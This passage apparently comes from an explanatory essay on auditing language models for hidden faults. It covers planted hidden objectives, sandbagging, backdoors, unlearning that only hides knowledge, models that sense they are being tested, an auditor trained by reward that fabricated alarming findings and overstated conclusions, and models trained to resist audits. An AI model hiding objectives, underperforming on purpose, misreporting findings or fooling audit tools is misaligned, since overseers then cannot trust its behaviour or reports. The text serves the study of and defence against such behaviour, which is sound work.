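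In 2025, Anthropic adapted the game to language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others. The auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The contributors included Carter and Olah, who had worked on the Activation Atlas, and Hubinger, who had described the original game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which cites the Anthropic study, applies the game to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability.

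When the fault is a wrong category, as with the dogs and cats, someone who knows the rule knows the whole fault. But a hidden objective can lead to many kinds of behaviour, some of which may never come up during the audit, so the auditor has to infer the objective from a few examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested their method of translating activations into text on an automated benchmark, where AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translations did better than those with the baseline tools, and some succeeded without the model's training data. This matters because an outside auditor may not get that data, and anyone who has it may be able to find the fault by searching it instead.

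The same researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the translations indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. Nobody had planted this belief, so finding it is more relevant to real audits than another success on the benchmark. The finding is also harder to verify without an answer key, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other techniques.

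### Auditing with ordinary neurons

These translations require training two extra language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* whether a model's own neurons could do some of the same work without any extra training. For each task, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words they made more likely.

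The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of examples.

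It makes sense that trained classifiers do better at detection. Someone with a thousand examples of harmful text can train a classifier to look for exactly what those examples have in common, while a neuron learned whatever was useful for predicting text. But an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has no examples to label, and can still use neurons because they are available before anyone has a theory about the fault. Nanda had made much the same point about autoencoders and simpler tools.

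Shone and Dunlap looked for the hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron adds a(x)·w to the residual stream, where a(x) is its activation on text x and w is a fixed vector. After fine-tuning, it adds a′(x)·w′. If w′ is nearly the same as w but a′(x) is very different from a(x), the neuron still contributes the same concept but does so on different texts. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. The test models included some with backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and some that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training.

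This is a form of model diffing, which the Clarity team was already working on in 2019. It's easier than the original auditing game because the auditor gets a copy of the model from before the change. That is realistic for a company checking its own fine-tuning, but the copy won't help with a fault that was already there before the change.

Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through something like a backdoor. A developer who saw only the model's lower score on dangerous questions might think the knowledge was gone. The researchers who trained these models had no reason to plant a fault for auditors to find, which makes this one of the more convincing uses of neurons so far.

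### False alarms

Unlike the person playing the 2019 game, real auditors don't know whether a network has a fault, so they can mistakenly report one that isn't there. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden fault, and an audit flags 90% of faulty models but also 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 faulty ones and 495 sound ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have a fault.

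Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a language model to audit others. Their auditor questions a model over several turns and does not inspect its activations. Rewarding it for finding concerning behaviour taught it to manufacture alarming findings, and rewarding it for identifying a planted behaviour taught it to state conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and they had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. The final auditor, based on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

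These results make it a little harder to show that looking inside models is worthwhile. If an auditor can find planted behaviours just by asking questions, researchers need to use interpretability to find something that questioning would not reveal. Claude's unspoken belief that it was being tested is a plausible example, since a model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may still give good answers.

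### Models that resist the audit

Researchers plant faults because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. They usually do this with a short period of extra training, or just with hidden instructions, as Rosu and Wang did for their training targets. Such faults may be more distinct than those that develop gradually over a model's whole training. Finding them is encouraging, but the same tools would probably do worse on natural faults.

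Companies now investigate faults that arise naturally. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into tracing the causes of models' recent misbehaviour. These investigations often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted. However, the investigators start from behaviour someone has already noticed, so they know much better where to look than an auditor examining a model before release.

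Hubinger's original case for auditing excluded models that try to deceive the tools, and that exclusion still looks right. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, which found that the auditing systems companies use largely fail against models that researchers had trained to resist them. Geirhos and colleagues had already built image classifiers to fool feature visualization. In both cases, people made the models resistant on purpose. A model that learned to resist auditing by itself would leave an auditor with even less information, because nobody would know what it was hiding or which tools it could fool.
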